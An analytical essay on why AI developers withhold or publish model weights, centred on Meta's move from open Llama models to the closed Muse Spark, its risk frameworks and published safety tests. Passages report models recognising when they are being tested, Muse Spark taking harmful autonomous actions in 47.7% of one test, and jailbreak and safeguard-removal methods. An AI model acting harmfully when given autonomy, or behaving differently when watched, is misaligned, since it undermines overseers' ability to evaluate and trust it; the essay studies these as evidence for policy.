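The flagships that developers were publishing or withholding in late 2026 were more than a year newer than o3 and gpt-oss. In 2025, neither of those models could break into any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one attempt out of ten. The tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's reassuring finding about hacking is clearly out of date.

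The biology results are also out of date, though there is less evidence of by how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Their participants struggled when the models got genetic sequences wrong, and newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using AI, and some models can now be connected to laboratory equipment.

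Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models trail closed ones by four months to a year, they will reach Opus 4.6's general level between mid-2026 and early 2027. They may not match its skill in biology, and Anthropic's uncertainty doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 is dangerous. But a trial of 2025 models isn't enough for a developer to dismiss the possibility that these later open models could give such help.

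Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous skill may go unnoticed before release. Tse and colleagues add that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, which makes tests of models with their safeguards intact less informative for the largest ones.

Developers need to test the late-2026 flagships before they can support a claim that these models are, or are not, too dangerous to publish. Their size may limit the risk, because fewer people can run or retrain models so much larger than gpt-oss.

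### What would justify withholding a model

A developer that says a particular model is too dangerous to publish should test the version attackers would have by removing the model's refusals and training it further in dangerous skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It should also state how much money and expertise it assumes an attacker has, and compare the results with a threshold it published beforehand. OpenAI fell short on the threshold comparison, which would matter even more if it were citing the threshold to withhold a model that earns money.

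The developer also needs to show that the weights would give attackers something they can't already download, or that the combined danger from open models has reached a level it refuses to add to. If it makes the second argument, it should apply the same limit to models it would profit from publishing.

Withholding the weights achieves little if an API gives attackers most of the help they would get from the weights. The developer would then have to restrict the API too. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API may override its refusals.

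It should also explain why a milder step, such as removing dangerous training data or giving vetted researchers access first, wouldn't be enough. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for intermediate risks, and suspending release when a model crosses a red line. They say Zhipu let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before wider access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. That makes its short delay look more cautious than the sales launch alone suggested, although this account comes partly from Zhipu.

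Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, as saying that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that it is safe. A developer that cites this uncertainty to justify withholding a model should say which results would lead it to publish and when it will reconsider. If a rival releases equally dangerous weights, the marginal-risk case for withholding that model largely disappears. A developer that still keeps it closed would need to cite a ceiling it had already set or a danger specific to its own model. Otherwise, revenue or secrecy would be the more likely reason.

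## Meta's path to a closed model, 2024 to April 2026

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gave two explanations for why Meta might publish fewer of its models. In a public memo that morning, he cited the dangers of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way). On a call with investors later that day, he began with the size of the newest models and the help they could give competitors. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg had mentioned both kinds of reason in 2024, when Meta was still publishing its leading models.

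### The 2024 case for open models

Zuckerberg made his best-known argument for open models in a July 2024 public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he expected AI to stay so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little. He also argued that open models would be safer because, if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and other institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check.

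He also argued that year that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for a closed developer (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta's results support this claim, with advertising bringing in $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2025 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

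Zuckerberg had explained what Meta hoped to gain from releasing its models openly in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. Meta had similarly published its server designs, and prices fell after the industry standardised on them. Zuckerberg also resented Apple for blocking features that Meta wanted to launch, and didn't want a few closed AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build.

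Meta was already trying to earn money from Llama's weights. The license required the largest companies to negotiate with Meta before reselling the model, and Zuckerberg wanted a share of the revenue. He didn't know how significant the income would be and said it wasn't the main thing Meta was doing.

### When Meta would stop

Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta wouldn't publish a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it wasn't responsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg gave no example and said the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate.

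That test is hard to apply to open weights. Patel pointed out that people can train away a model's safeguards, and Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue. Patel also doubted that defenders with stronger AI could stop a biological attack as they might stop a hacker. Zuckerberg conceded he didn't know, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training. Patel said he wished Meta had a written rule for withholding a model, as other laboratories had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence.

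Patel then asked Zuckerberg whether he would still publish a model that had cost $10 billion and was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," he replied. The question is close to the same-decision test with the danger removed, and his answer was conditional. He added that the economics would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be commoditising its own product. He didn't think Meta had reached that point.

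In one conversation two years before Muse Spark, Zuckerberg gave both a safety reason and a commercial reason that could lead Meta to stop publishing its models. He didn't define either precisely enough for an outsider to know when it applied.

### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. An infrastructure director at Meta reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might beat even the next version of Llama.

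Llama 4 came out that April and failed to win over developers. Meta also had to deny that it had trained the model on test questions to raise its scores (Fortune, 2026). CNBC's sources, quoted by Siegler, traced Llama 4's problems to the success of R1, which had made Meta reconsider Llama's architecture. According to a New York Times report summarised in TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had also finished training Behemoth, its most powerful open model, but delayed the release because the model performed poorly in internal tests. If so, Meta first held back Behemoth because it wasn't good enough, not because releasing it would be dangerous or hurt sales.

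Zuckerberg was still defending openness that spring. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from around the time of Meta's first conference for Llama developers, he said people who build on a closed company's API have to accept that the company can change it.

In June Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, a company that labels training data. The stake was 49% and non-voting, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that on 30 June Zuckerberg made him Meta's first chief AI officer and put the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

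Two weeks later, the New York Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that Wang and a few other senior members of the laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta said that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that it would keep training both open and closed models. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, dismissed this as spin and wondered whether people inside Meta had leaked the story to stop the change. If they did, they may have made the plan sound more advanced than it was. TechCrunch noted that Zuckerberg would still have had to approve the change.

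Meta's statement was literally accurate, since Zuckerberg had told Patel the year before that he might not publish everything. But a closed flagship would have been a large change even if Meta kept releasing smaller open models.

Llama 4's failure is a more plausible cause of that change than any new fear of misuse, because a weak model isn't more dangerous than a strong one. Developers who don't use a model don't improve it, so Meta was getting less of the benefit Zuckerberg had described in 2024. Siegler thought it unfair to blame openness for Llama 4's quality. That may be right, but executives often change several things at once after a public failure.

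The people making the decisions had changed too. *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Wang advocates closed models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had predicted that the open platform would win, and by December he was leaving. These personnel changes make it harder to explain Meta's change of policy as the same decision-makers reacting to new circumstances. The sources didn't explain whether Wang prefers closed models for safety, for revenue or out of habit.

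### Two explanations on one day

In Meta's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name a particular danger or a level of capability at which Meta would stop publishing its models, and he did not mention competitors.

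On the call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and "even greater returns" on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg said it hadn't particularly changed. He brought up the safety concerns last, after saying that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, so Meta had to wonder whether publishing them was helpful or "just primarily helping competitors".

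His point about size was also partly about competitors. A small company that can't run a huge model gets little from its weights, but a rival with its own data centres can run the model, study it and train on its outputs. Rivals therefore get a greater share of the benefit as models get larger. This reasoning leaves out companies that rent the hardware or pay a specialist host.

On the call, Zuckerberg raised safety with investors even though Anmuth had asked about returns, and he told them that he expected Meta to remain a leader in open models. If he had only wanted to please them, he could have promised to sell the best model. The call therefore doesn't quite fit a reading of the two statements in which he gave the public a respectable reason and shareholders a profitable one.

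The memo has a different weakness as an explanation for Muse Spark. Zuckerberg was writing about superintelligence, which he described as "now in sight", not as something Meta had built. His warning could justify withholding a much more capable future model, but to apply it to Muse Spark, Meta would need to show that the model was already dangerous in some relevant way.

### The worry about rivals using Llama

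Some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, according to unnamed sources in CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). The Next Web (2026) noted that DeepSeek had distilled R1 into smaller models built on Llama and Qwen. Siegler suggested that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama itself.

In April 2024, Zuckerberg told Patel that companies around the world had built new models from Llama 2's architecture. This didn't seem to bother him, because he thought each new generation of Llama would be a big step beyond what those companies could do. By early 2025, that was no longer a safe assumption.

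Meta was also learning from its rivals' open models. It reconsidered Llama's design after seeing R1, and Wagner and Griffin's sources said the new laboratory was training its next model partly by distilling Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. A developer can use other companies' weights whether or not it publishes its own, so it gives up the least by using theirs and withholding its own. If every developer did this, there would soon be no new open models to use.

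Meta also tightened control over its research papers in 2025. Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Meta's long-standing research lab, FAIR, had to put papers through an additional review before publishing them. They noted that sharing research can help competitors.

Worry about rivals can be a safety worry. In 2016, for example, Sutskever feared that someone unscrupulous might copy OpenAI's work. Zuckerberg told Patel that he lay awake thinking about an untrustworthy government or company having far stronger AI than anyone else, but his proposed remedy was to make good open models widely available. The complaints CNBC reported sound more like ordinary annoyance that a competitor had profited from Meta's work.

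### The Avocado reports

On 9 December 2025, CNBC reported that Meta was working on a successor to Llama, codenamed Avocado, and that it could be proprietary. The next day, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might launch Avocado as a closed model and sell access to it, with the launch expected in the spring. Both outlets cited anonymous sources, and Meta's only on-record comment to CNBC was that training was on schedule.

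The claim became firmer as other outlets repeated it. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* noted that both original reports had said only that the model "could" be proprietary, but The Decoder wrote that Meta was *expected* to launch it closed. A reader of several such summaries might have thought the evidence was growing, when it still came from two reports a day apart, possibly with some of the same sources.

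Muse Spark fits the description of Avocado well. Wang's laboratory released it on 8 April 2026, within the spring window Bloomberg had predicted, and Meta kept it closed. But Meta wasn't yet selling it widely. The model powered the assistant in Meta's own app and website, and Meta offered selected partners a "private preview" through an API. Fortune observed that this limited access made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sell.

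StartupIntros (2026) reported at the time that Meta planned both a paid API and an open version. Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta launched the paid API in July 2026, the month it released Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg said then that the company was focusing on strong models "at very low cost". The main part of Bloomberg's story was therefore confirmed, since Meta closed the model and began selling access three months later.

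That delay suggests that API income wasn't the only commercial reason. From April to July, withholding the weights mainly gave Meta exclusive use of the model in its own products. Its assistant had more than a billion monthly users in mid-2025, and Muse Spark was due to reach WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook within weeks of launch. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta publishes low-level infrastructure but not the code for Instagram. If he had come to see the model as part of the product, then by his 2024 reasoning he would have kept it closed even without an API.

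### Pressure from investors

Meta's spending gave investors a reason to ask for income from AI. In July 2025 the company forecast capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year, about $30 billion more than in 2024. In October it raised the bottom of that range to $70 billion. Anmuth inferred from Meta's comments that spending might exceed $100 billion in 2026.

Meta pays for servers and data centres when it buys them, then deducts their cost from its profits over several years as depreciation. Better advertising tools earn some of the money back, and Susan Li, the finance chief, said on the July call that Meta could measure that return well. But she didn't expect generative AI, including chatbots and language models, to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026. Selling access to a model would produce revenue that investors could compare with the cost.

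No analyst on the call asked Meta to close its models. Anmuth came closest when he mentioned openness and returns in the same question. Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether Meta might make money by letting outsiders use its computing capacity, and Li said the company wasn't really thinking about that. Executives had reportedly discussed a closed model earlier that month. If that report and Li's answer are both accurate, some of Meta's leaders wanted to close the model before the company had a settled plan to sell computing to outsiders, although selling a model is a different business from renting out servers.

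In December, CNBC reported that Wall Street wanted to see how Meta would earn a return on the money it had spent on Wang and his team. KeyBanc analysts wrote that Meta had entered the year as an AI winner and now faced more questions about its investments, though they still recommended the shares.

Zuckerberg has resisted investor pressure before. Patel reminded him that he had persisted with the metaverse, his virtual-reality project, "even though the market was hammering you for it". Zuckerberg also said in that interview that many investors couldn't understand why Meta would give its models away, and assumed it would later make them proprietary. He kept releasing open models for another year. Investors' views alone are therefore unlikely to explain Meta's move to a closed model, but they probably counted for more once Llama had disappointed and costs had grown.

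The pressure also didn't reliably push Meta towards closed models. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the company's second-quarter results in late July 2026. Within two weeks, Zuckerberg had published an essay favouring American open models, and Meta had said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026).

### The share price on launch day

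Meta's shares rose sharply when it launched Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported a 6% rise while the market was open, and Roshan's *Meta stock rockets 9% after unveiling new AI model 'Muse Spark'* (2026) reported a rise of around 9%. StockStory's *Meta (META) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) attributed much of the rise to the closed release, saying that investors hoped it would help Meta turn its AI spending into profit.

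Most other shares also rose that day, because President Trump had announced a two-week suspension of attacks on Iran. Roshan reported gains of 2.6% for the S&P 500 and 3.3% for the Nasdaq Composite. Stocktwits (2026) reported that Meta rose 6.5%. Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain from Meta's reported gains leaves roughly 3 to 6 percentage points that might be specific to Meta, and less if its shares usually swing more than the index.

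Even that remainder doesn't measure what investors thought of the decision to close the model. They learned on the same day that Meta had finished its first major model in more than a year, and roughly how good it was. Post, the Bank of America analyst, noted that the launch had come earlier than press reports suggested and should improve Meta's AI capabilities. In December, Bloomberg had already reported the decision to close the model, and share prices should react mainly to what investors didn't already expect. Zuckerberg also promised new open models on the day of the launch.

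A better test would be a day when the news was mostly about Meta's move to a closed model. The closest example is 10 December 2025, when Bloomberg published its report on Avocado and Meta's shares fell, according to Sun (2025).

| Date | News about Meta | Meta's shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Strong results; Zuckerberg says Meta will keep publishing leading models | Up as much as 11% after hours | Not compared |
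| 10 December 2025 | Report that the next model may be closed and paid | Down 1% | S&P 500 up 0.7% |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark launches as a closed model | Up 6% to 9% | S&P 500 up 2.6% |

The December fall doesn't show that investors dislike closed models, either. Shares often move 1% for no clear reason, and Bloomberg also reported that Meta was using a Chinese model in training, which may have worried some investors. The July figure, from Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025), at least shows that investors could be enthusiastic about Meta while it was spending heavily and still publishing its models.

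Even a clean measurement showing that investors welcomed the closed model would not establish Zuckerberg's motive, because he might have closed it for another reason. Evidence that investors' reaction motivated him would have to predate the decision, such as a board paper predicting how the market would respond. Semafor's *Meta races to catch up to AI giants with new model* (2026) reported that analysts' question after the launch was whether Meta had fallen too far behind its rivals.

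### Applying the timing test

The dates are fairly clear, but the quality of the evidence behind them varies.

| Date | Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Meta will stop publishing if it becomes irresponsible, and will publish a safe model if that helps Meta | Zuckerberg |
| July 2025 | Leaders of the new laboratory discussed replacing Behemoth with a closed model | Two unnamed people |
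| 30 July 2025 | Safety, size and help to competitors are reasons to publish less | Zuckerberg |
| December 2025 | Some staff were upset that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama | Unnamed people |
| December 2025 | Wang favours closed models | Unnamed people |
| December 2025 | Meta may close Avocado and sell access | Unnamed people |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark is closed, with open models to follow | Meta and Zuckerberg |
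| July 2026 | Meta sells access through an API | Meta |

Every account of an internal push to close or sell the model comes from anonymous sources. Later events confirmed much of what these sources said Meta might do, which makes them more credible in general. Their accounts are weaker evidence of Meta's reasons, because a person could know that a closed model was coming without having been present when Zuckerberg agreed to it.

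Bloomberg reported the plan to sell access about four months before the launch, and before Meta had published its safety findings on Muse Spark, so those findings can't have prompted the plan. They could still have affected the final decision, because the sources said only that Meta *might* close the model. Meta may also have had unpublished early test results. The July 2025 discussion is harder to explain by test results, because the laboratory was only weeks old and Muse Spark was nine months from release.

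The timing also supports the safety explanation. In April 2024, Zuckerberg said that dangerous capabilities could end open release. This was before R1, Llama 4's failure, the Scale AI deal or any reported plan to sell a model, so he can't have invented the idea to excuse a later commercial decision. He repeated it in a July 2025 memo, before the Avocado reports. The memo is less independent evidence, though, because the press had already reported that his new executives were considering a closed model.

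In 2024 Zuckerberg agreed that some models are too dangerous to publish, but that is weaker evidence than an early plan would be. Almost any AI executive would agree, and saying so committed Meta to nothing. He also stated his commercial condition in the same interview, so his early mention of danger doesn't favour the safety explanation over the commercial one. It matters more which of his conditions had come true by April 2026.

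The commercial condition had largely been met. The model had become central to Meta's products, the company was preparing to sell access, and Zuckerberg had said that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors. By the same-decision test, Meta would probably have withheld Muse Spark in April even if nobody there had worried about misuse. The main reason for doubt is that Meta promised open versions so soon, which a company intent on protecting sales did not need to do. Whether the safety condition had also been met depends on what Meta found when it tested the model, and on whether its risk framework specified which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to publish, something Zuckerberg had declined to tell Patel.

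## Meta's risk framework and the Muse Spark decision

In April 2024, Patel told Zuckerberg he wished Meta had a written rule for withholding a model. Ten months later the company published one, the Frontier AI Framework. Meta revised it on 7 April 2026 and launched Muse Spark the next day. About three weeks later, Meta reported that, without safeguards, Muse Spark might help people make chemical or biological weapons.

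### The first framework

Meta (2025) started from the "catastrophic outcomes" it wanted to prevent, which involved cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. An outcome counted only if it would be devastating, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Meta also had to be able to describe how it could plausibly happen, and the outcome had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

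For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, or ways someone might use a model to cause it. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, a small group learns enough from a model to complete complex laboratory work. In a cyber scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched company network by itself, for much less than criminals charge.

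Meta tested whether a model had the abilities a scenario required, then gave it one of three ratings. The 2026 revision kept the ratings but changed what they meant.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with a scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy with mitigations |
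| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards can't prevent it: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards can't prevent it: develop with mitigations |

The 2025 instructions left room for a model's risk rating to change. If a model was high-risk, Meta was supposed to add safeguards until the risk was moderate. If it was critical, Meta would pause and check whether any other obstacle would still keep the scenario from leading to disaster. If it found one, Meta could add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again. This was reasonable, because a model can help with one stage of an attack without making the whole attack possible, but it also let Meta change the test after a model had failed it.

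The framework set no score at which help counted as "significant". Meta said testing wasn't yet good enough to support one, and left the final judgement to senior managers.

Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the word "uniquely" left unclear whether Meta's model still counted if another model or a small team of human experts could do the same thing. The group also complained that a model had to have all the abilities a scenario required, so one that helped with a single important step could escape the restrictions. It concluded that companies' self-governance wasn't enough.

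The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly defended Meta's approach. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a threshold based only on what a model can do may miss how people would use it. The same knowledge of viruses helps both vaccine researchers and attackers, so it makes some sense to start from the attack. But this doesn't explain what Meta meant by "uniquely".

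### What changed the day before the launch

The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, made "substantially contribute" the main standard. A model meets this standard if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, but it must be an essential, controlling factor to "uniquely enable" the outcome. A model can now be high-risk even if an attacker could get similar help elsewhere. This change addresses much of the Center for AI Policy's objection, although Meta kept "uniquely enable" as one way to reach the critical level.

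The new framework sets a stricter standard but is looser about what Meta must do. At every risk level, Meta may now go ahead once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This weakens the rule for critical models, which the old framework put under the heading "stop development". The change matters less for high-risk models, because the old framework also called for reducing their risk to moderate.

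Meta also made a less visible change to what counts as net new. It now asks whether someone could cause the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the 2025 wording, if a rival published a model that could guide a beginner through making a toxin, Meta could have argued that this model was now an existing tool, so the danger was no longer new. The 2026 wording rules out that argument, so a competitor's release no longer lowers Meta's standard.

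Meta doesn't use the new baseline consistently throughout the document. It lists uplift studies among its possible tests, and in the glossary it describes the comparison group in such a study as having textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Such a study would measure marginal risk, which Meta apparently meant to move away from with the new wording.

The change log mentions neither the new baseline nor the removal of a promise about open models. In 2025, Meta wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The 2026 version of the passage still lists transparency as a benefit of sharing weights but leaves out that intention. Zhu found that companies are more likely to leave out changes that weaken their commitments, but Meta also left out the new baseline, which made its rules stricter.

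Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" one day before launching a model it rated high-risk. The timing looks suspicious, but the old framework probably allowed the launch too. It called for mitigating high-risk models, and its glossary classified use in Meta's own products as a "closed deployment", separate from a release to outsiders. The wording was ambiguous, though, because the framework also called for limiting access to a high-risk model to a core research team.

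The new baseline is more relevant to why the weights stayed private. Under the old one, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark was safe to publish because it added little to the open models people already had, but that argument no longer works. Together, the changes made it easier to launch Muse Spark as a closed product and harder to release its weights. The revision suited a company that had reportedly been planning a closed model since at least December, though Meta may simply have improved its rules, and the stricter baseline also applies to its later models.

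### How the framework treats open weights

Meta doesn't rule out publishing weights but requires tougher tests first. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering, while for an open model it also considers attackers who can retrain it. Before an open release, Meta says it will train the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get from it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. To open a model it first launched as closed, Meta must update the model's safety report.

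A high-risk model can therefore be acceptable as a closed product but not as an open one. In Meta's example of an acceptable result for chemical and biological risks, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when the questioner uses common tricks. A model offered through an app can reach those rates with good refusals, but a high-risk open model would need safeguards that survive retraining, such as the removal of dangerous knowledge.

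The framework can give Meta a reason to withhold a model's weights, but it never requires Meta to publish them. According to a note beside the moderate rating, final decisions "may also consider additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework". Meta could therefore keep a harmless model closed to protect sales without violating the framework. Outsiders can use the framework to check whether Meta released a model that was too dangerous, but they can't use it to learn why Meta withheld a safe one.

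### What the tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives the ratings behind the launch.

| Risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta based the high rating partly on tests of ordinary scientific skill. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and matched or beat other leading models at many tasks involving DNA sequences. Meta also worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks, ranging from making a chemical agent to avoiding detection, that might stop an attacker who had no help from the model. A separate group of security consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that Muse Spark without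 safeguards could lower barriers for attackers.

Meta concluded that it could not "rule out the possibility" of Muse Spark contributing substantially to a biological attack. That is a reasonable basis for caution, because nobody can run a realistic trial of such an attack. But these results did not prove that the model would make an attack possible, so the finding is weaker than "high risk" suggests. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices also showed how far good test scores can be from success in a laboratory.

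In published tests, the Meta AI assistant refused 98% of the harmful BioTIER questions, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for GPT-5.4. Meta also described systems for deterring persistent misuse and for spotting worrying patterns in a user's behaviour over time. It gave few details, to avoid helping people get around them, so outsiders can't tell how much these systems reduce the risk.

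Muse Spark's cybersecurity results gave Meta little reason to keep the weights private. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges on Cybench, a standard hacking test, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Muse Spark completed 70% of isolated hacking tasks but none of ten attacks that required moving through several machines. Meta concluded that the model could not combine its separate skills into a full attack.

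Meta's results on loss of control were less favorable. In a test called Agentic Misalignment, which checks whether a model takes harmful actions when working with some autonomy, Muse Spark took such actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework Meta had published the day before launch gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate. Meta presents that limit as provisional and may have chosen it without knowing Muse Spark's score, but outsiders can't check whether it knew.

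Meta also had to consider whether Muse Spark behaved differently when it recognised a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of such recognition it had seen in any model. On Meta's own tests, Muse Spark's responses mentioned that it might be being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% of those from internal ones. Meta found little sign that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, and no sign that it affected the tests of dangerous abilities.

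Meta didn't test an open release of Muse Spark, which is the biggest gap in its safety report for the decision about weights. It excluded malicious retraining because it assumed users would not have the weights. The chemical and biological assessment covered Meta's own products "without an API", even though selected partners already had a private API preview. The report therefore supports launching Muse Spark inside Meta's assistant, but it supports keeping the weights private only indirectly, by showing what the model could do with most of its refusals removed.

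### Wang's explanation

After the launch, Alexandr Wang linked the decision to the test results. telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that Muse Spark stayed closed because Meta had found risks it couldn't safely contain in an open release. Wang told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology. He also said that other laboratories were having the same problem as their models grew.

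If Wang is right about "early training", Meta may have seen warning signs before December 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the company might sell a closed model. That would weaken the timing argument against the safety explanation. But Wang didn't give a date, and worrying results probably don't explain why Meta was already discussing a closed model in July 2025, as reported at the time.

The safety report gives Wang's account some support. Before the full launch, Meta tried early versions of Muse Spark on a small share of its users, with chemical and biological safeguards switched on. So Meta was worried about these risks before it had to explain the launch. The trials don't show whether anyone at Meta had wanted to publish the weights and changed their mind because of the results. A dated test result and a discussion of what it meant for open release would be much better evidence.

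Meta risked little with Wang's statement, because telling a financial news channel that a model is dangerously capable also tells investors that it is good. But Wang named a field, biology, which Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo had not done, and Meta's published tests support his claim.

On 13 May Wang gave a long interview to the podcast Core Memory, which billed it as the first time he had spoken about Muse Spark. SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta* reports that he presented the model as an appetizer for what Meta would build next. This is compatible with the model being too risky to publish. A model can trail the best ones overall and still know enough biology to be dangerous, since most leading models did well on the biology tests.

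### The safety argument, premise by premise

Neither Wang nor the safety report spells out the whole argument for keeping the weights private. Put together from the framework, the test results and Wang's explanation, it goes like this:

1. Without safeguards, Muse Spark could substantially help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Meta's safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level as long as Meta runs the model.
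3. Some of those safeguards would not work on copies that people downloaded.
4. The safeguards left in the downloaded copies would not reduce the risk enough.
5. Meta should not publish a model when the remaining risk is too high.

If all five are true, Meta was right to withhold the weights in April 2026.

Meta's evidence that an unprotected Muse Spark could help an attacker is decent but not conclusive. The tests may have understated the danger, since Meta ran the 44 attack-related tasks without internet access or other tools. The potential harm is so large that being unable to rule it out is probably enough to justify some restriction.

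There is also fairly good evidence that the safeguards work in Meta's own products, at least against simple attacks. Meta tried five common tricks on the assistant, such as hiding a dangerous request inside a poem, and it still refused most of the biology questions. Adaptive attackers are harder to stop. On a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several turns got past the model 44.6% of the time, more often than it got past GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. That test didn't include the assistant's extra protections. Even so, keeping the model closed reduces misuse but doesn't eliminate it.

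The strongest part of the safety argument is that Meta can't apply some safeguards, such as account monitoring, to copies of the model that other people run from released weights. This is true however capable Muse Spark is and however well Meta trained it. Better refusals wouldn't solve the problem, because Meta still wouldn't know who was trying to get around them.

The safeguards left in a downloaded copy would probably be too weak, since people can easily remove trained refusals. This is less certain, though, because Meta didn't test it. Meta could also have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model and then tested whether retraining restored it. Its launch-day promise to publish open versions suggests that it thought the problem might be solvable. So this step supports withholding Muse Spark until Meta had done that work, but not permanently.

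The last premise is a value judgement that depends on whether Meta counts only the marginal risk from its model or all the dangerous help the model could give. A comparison in Meta's safety report makes this choice hard to avoid.

### The open models in Meta's own tests

Meta gave the 44 attack-related tasks to three open-weight models and a version of Muse Spark with most of its refusals removed. It didn't name the three, but described the strongest, "OSS Model A", as close to the best open model then available. Experts had written a scoring guide for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average.

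| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 15 | 10 (66.7%) | 8 (53.3%) |
| Biological | 16 | 8 (50.0%) | 9 (56.3%) |
| Operational, such as planning and secrecy | 13 | 12 (92%) | 12 (92%) |
| All | 44 | 30 (68%) | 29 (66%) |

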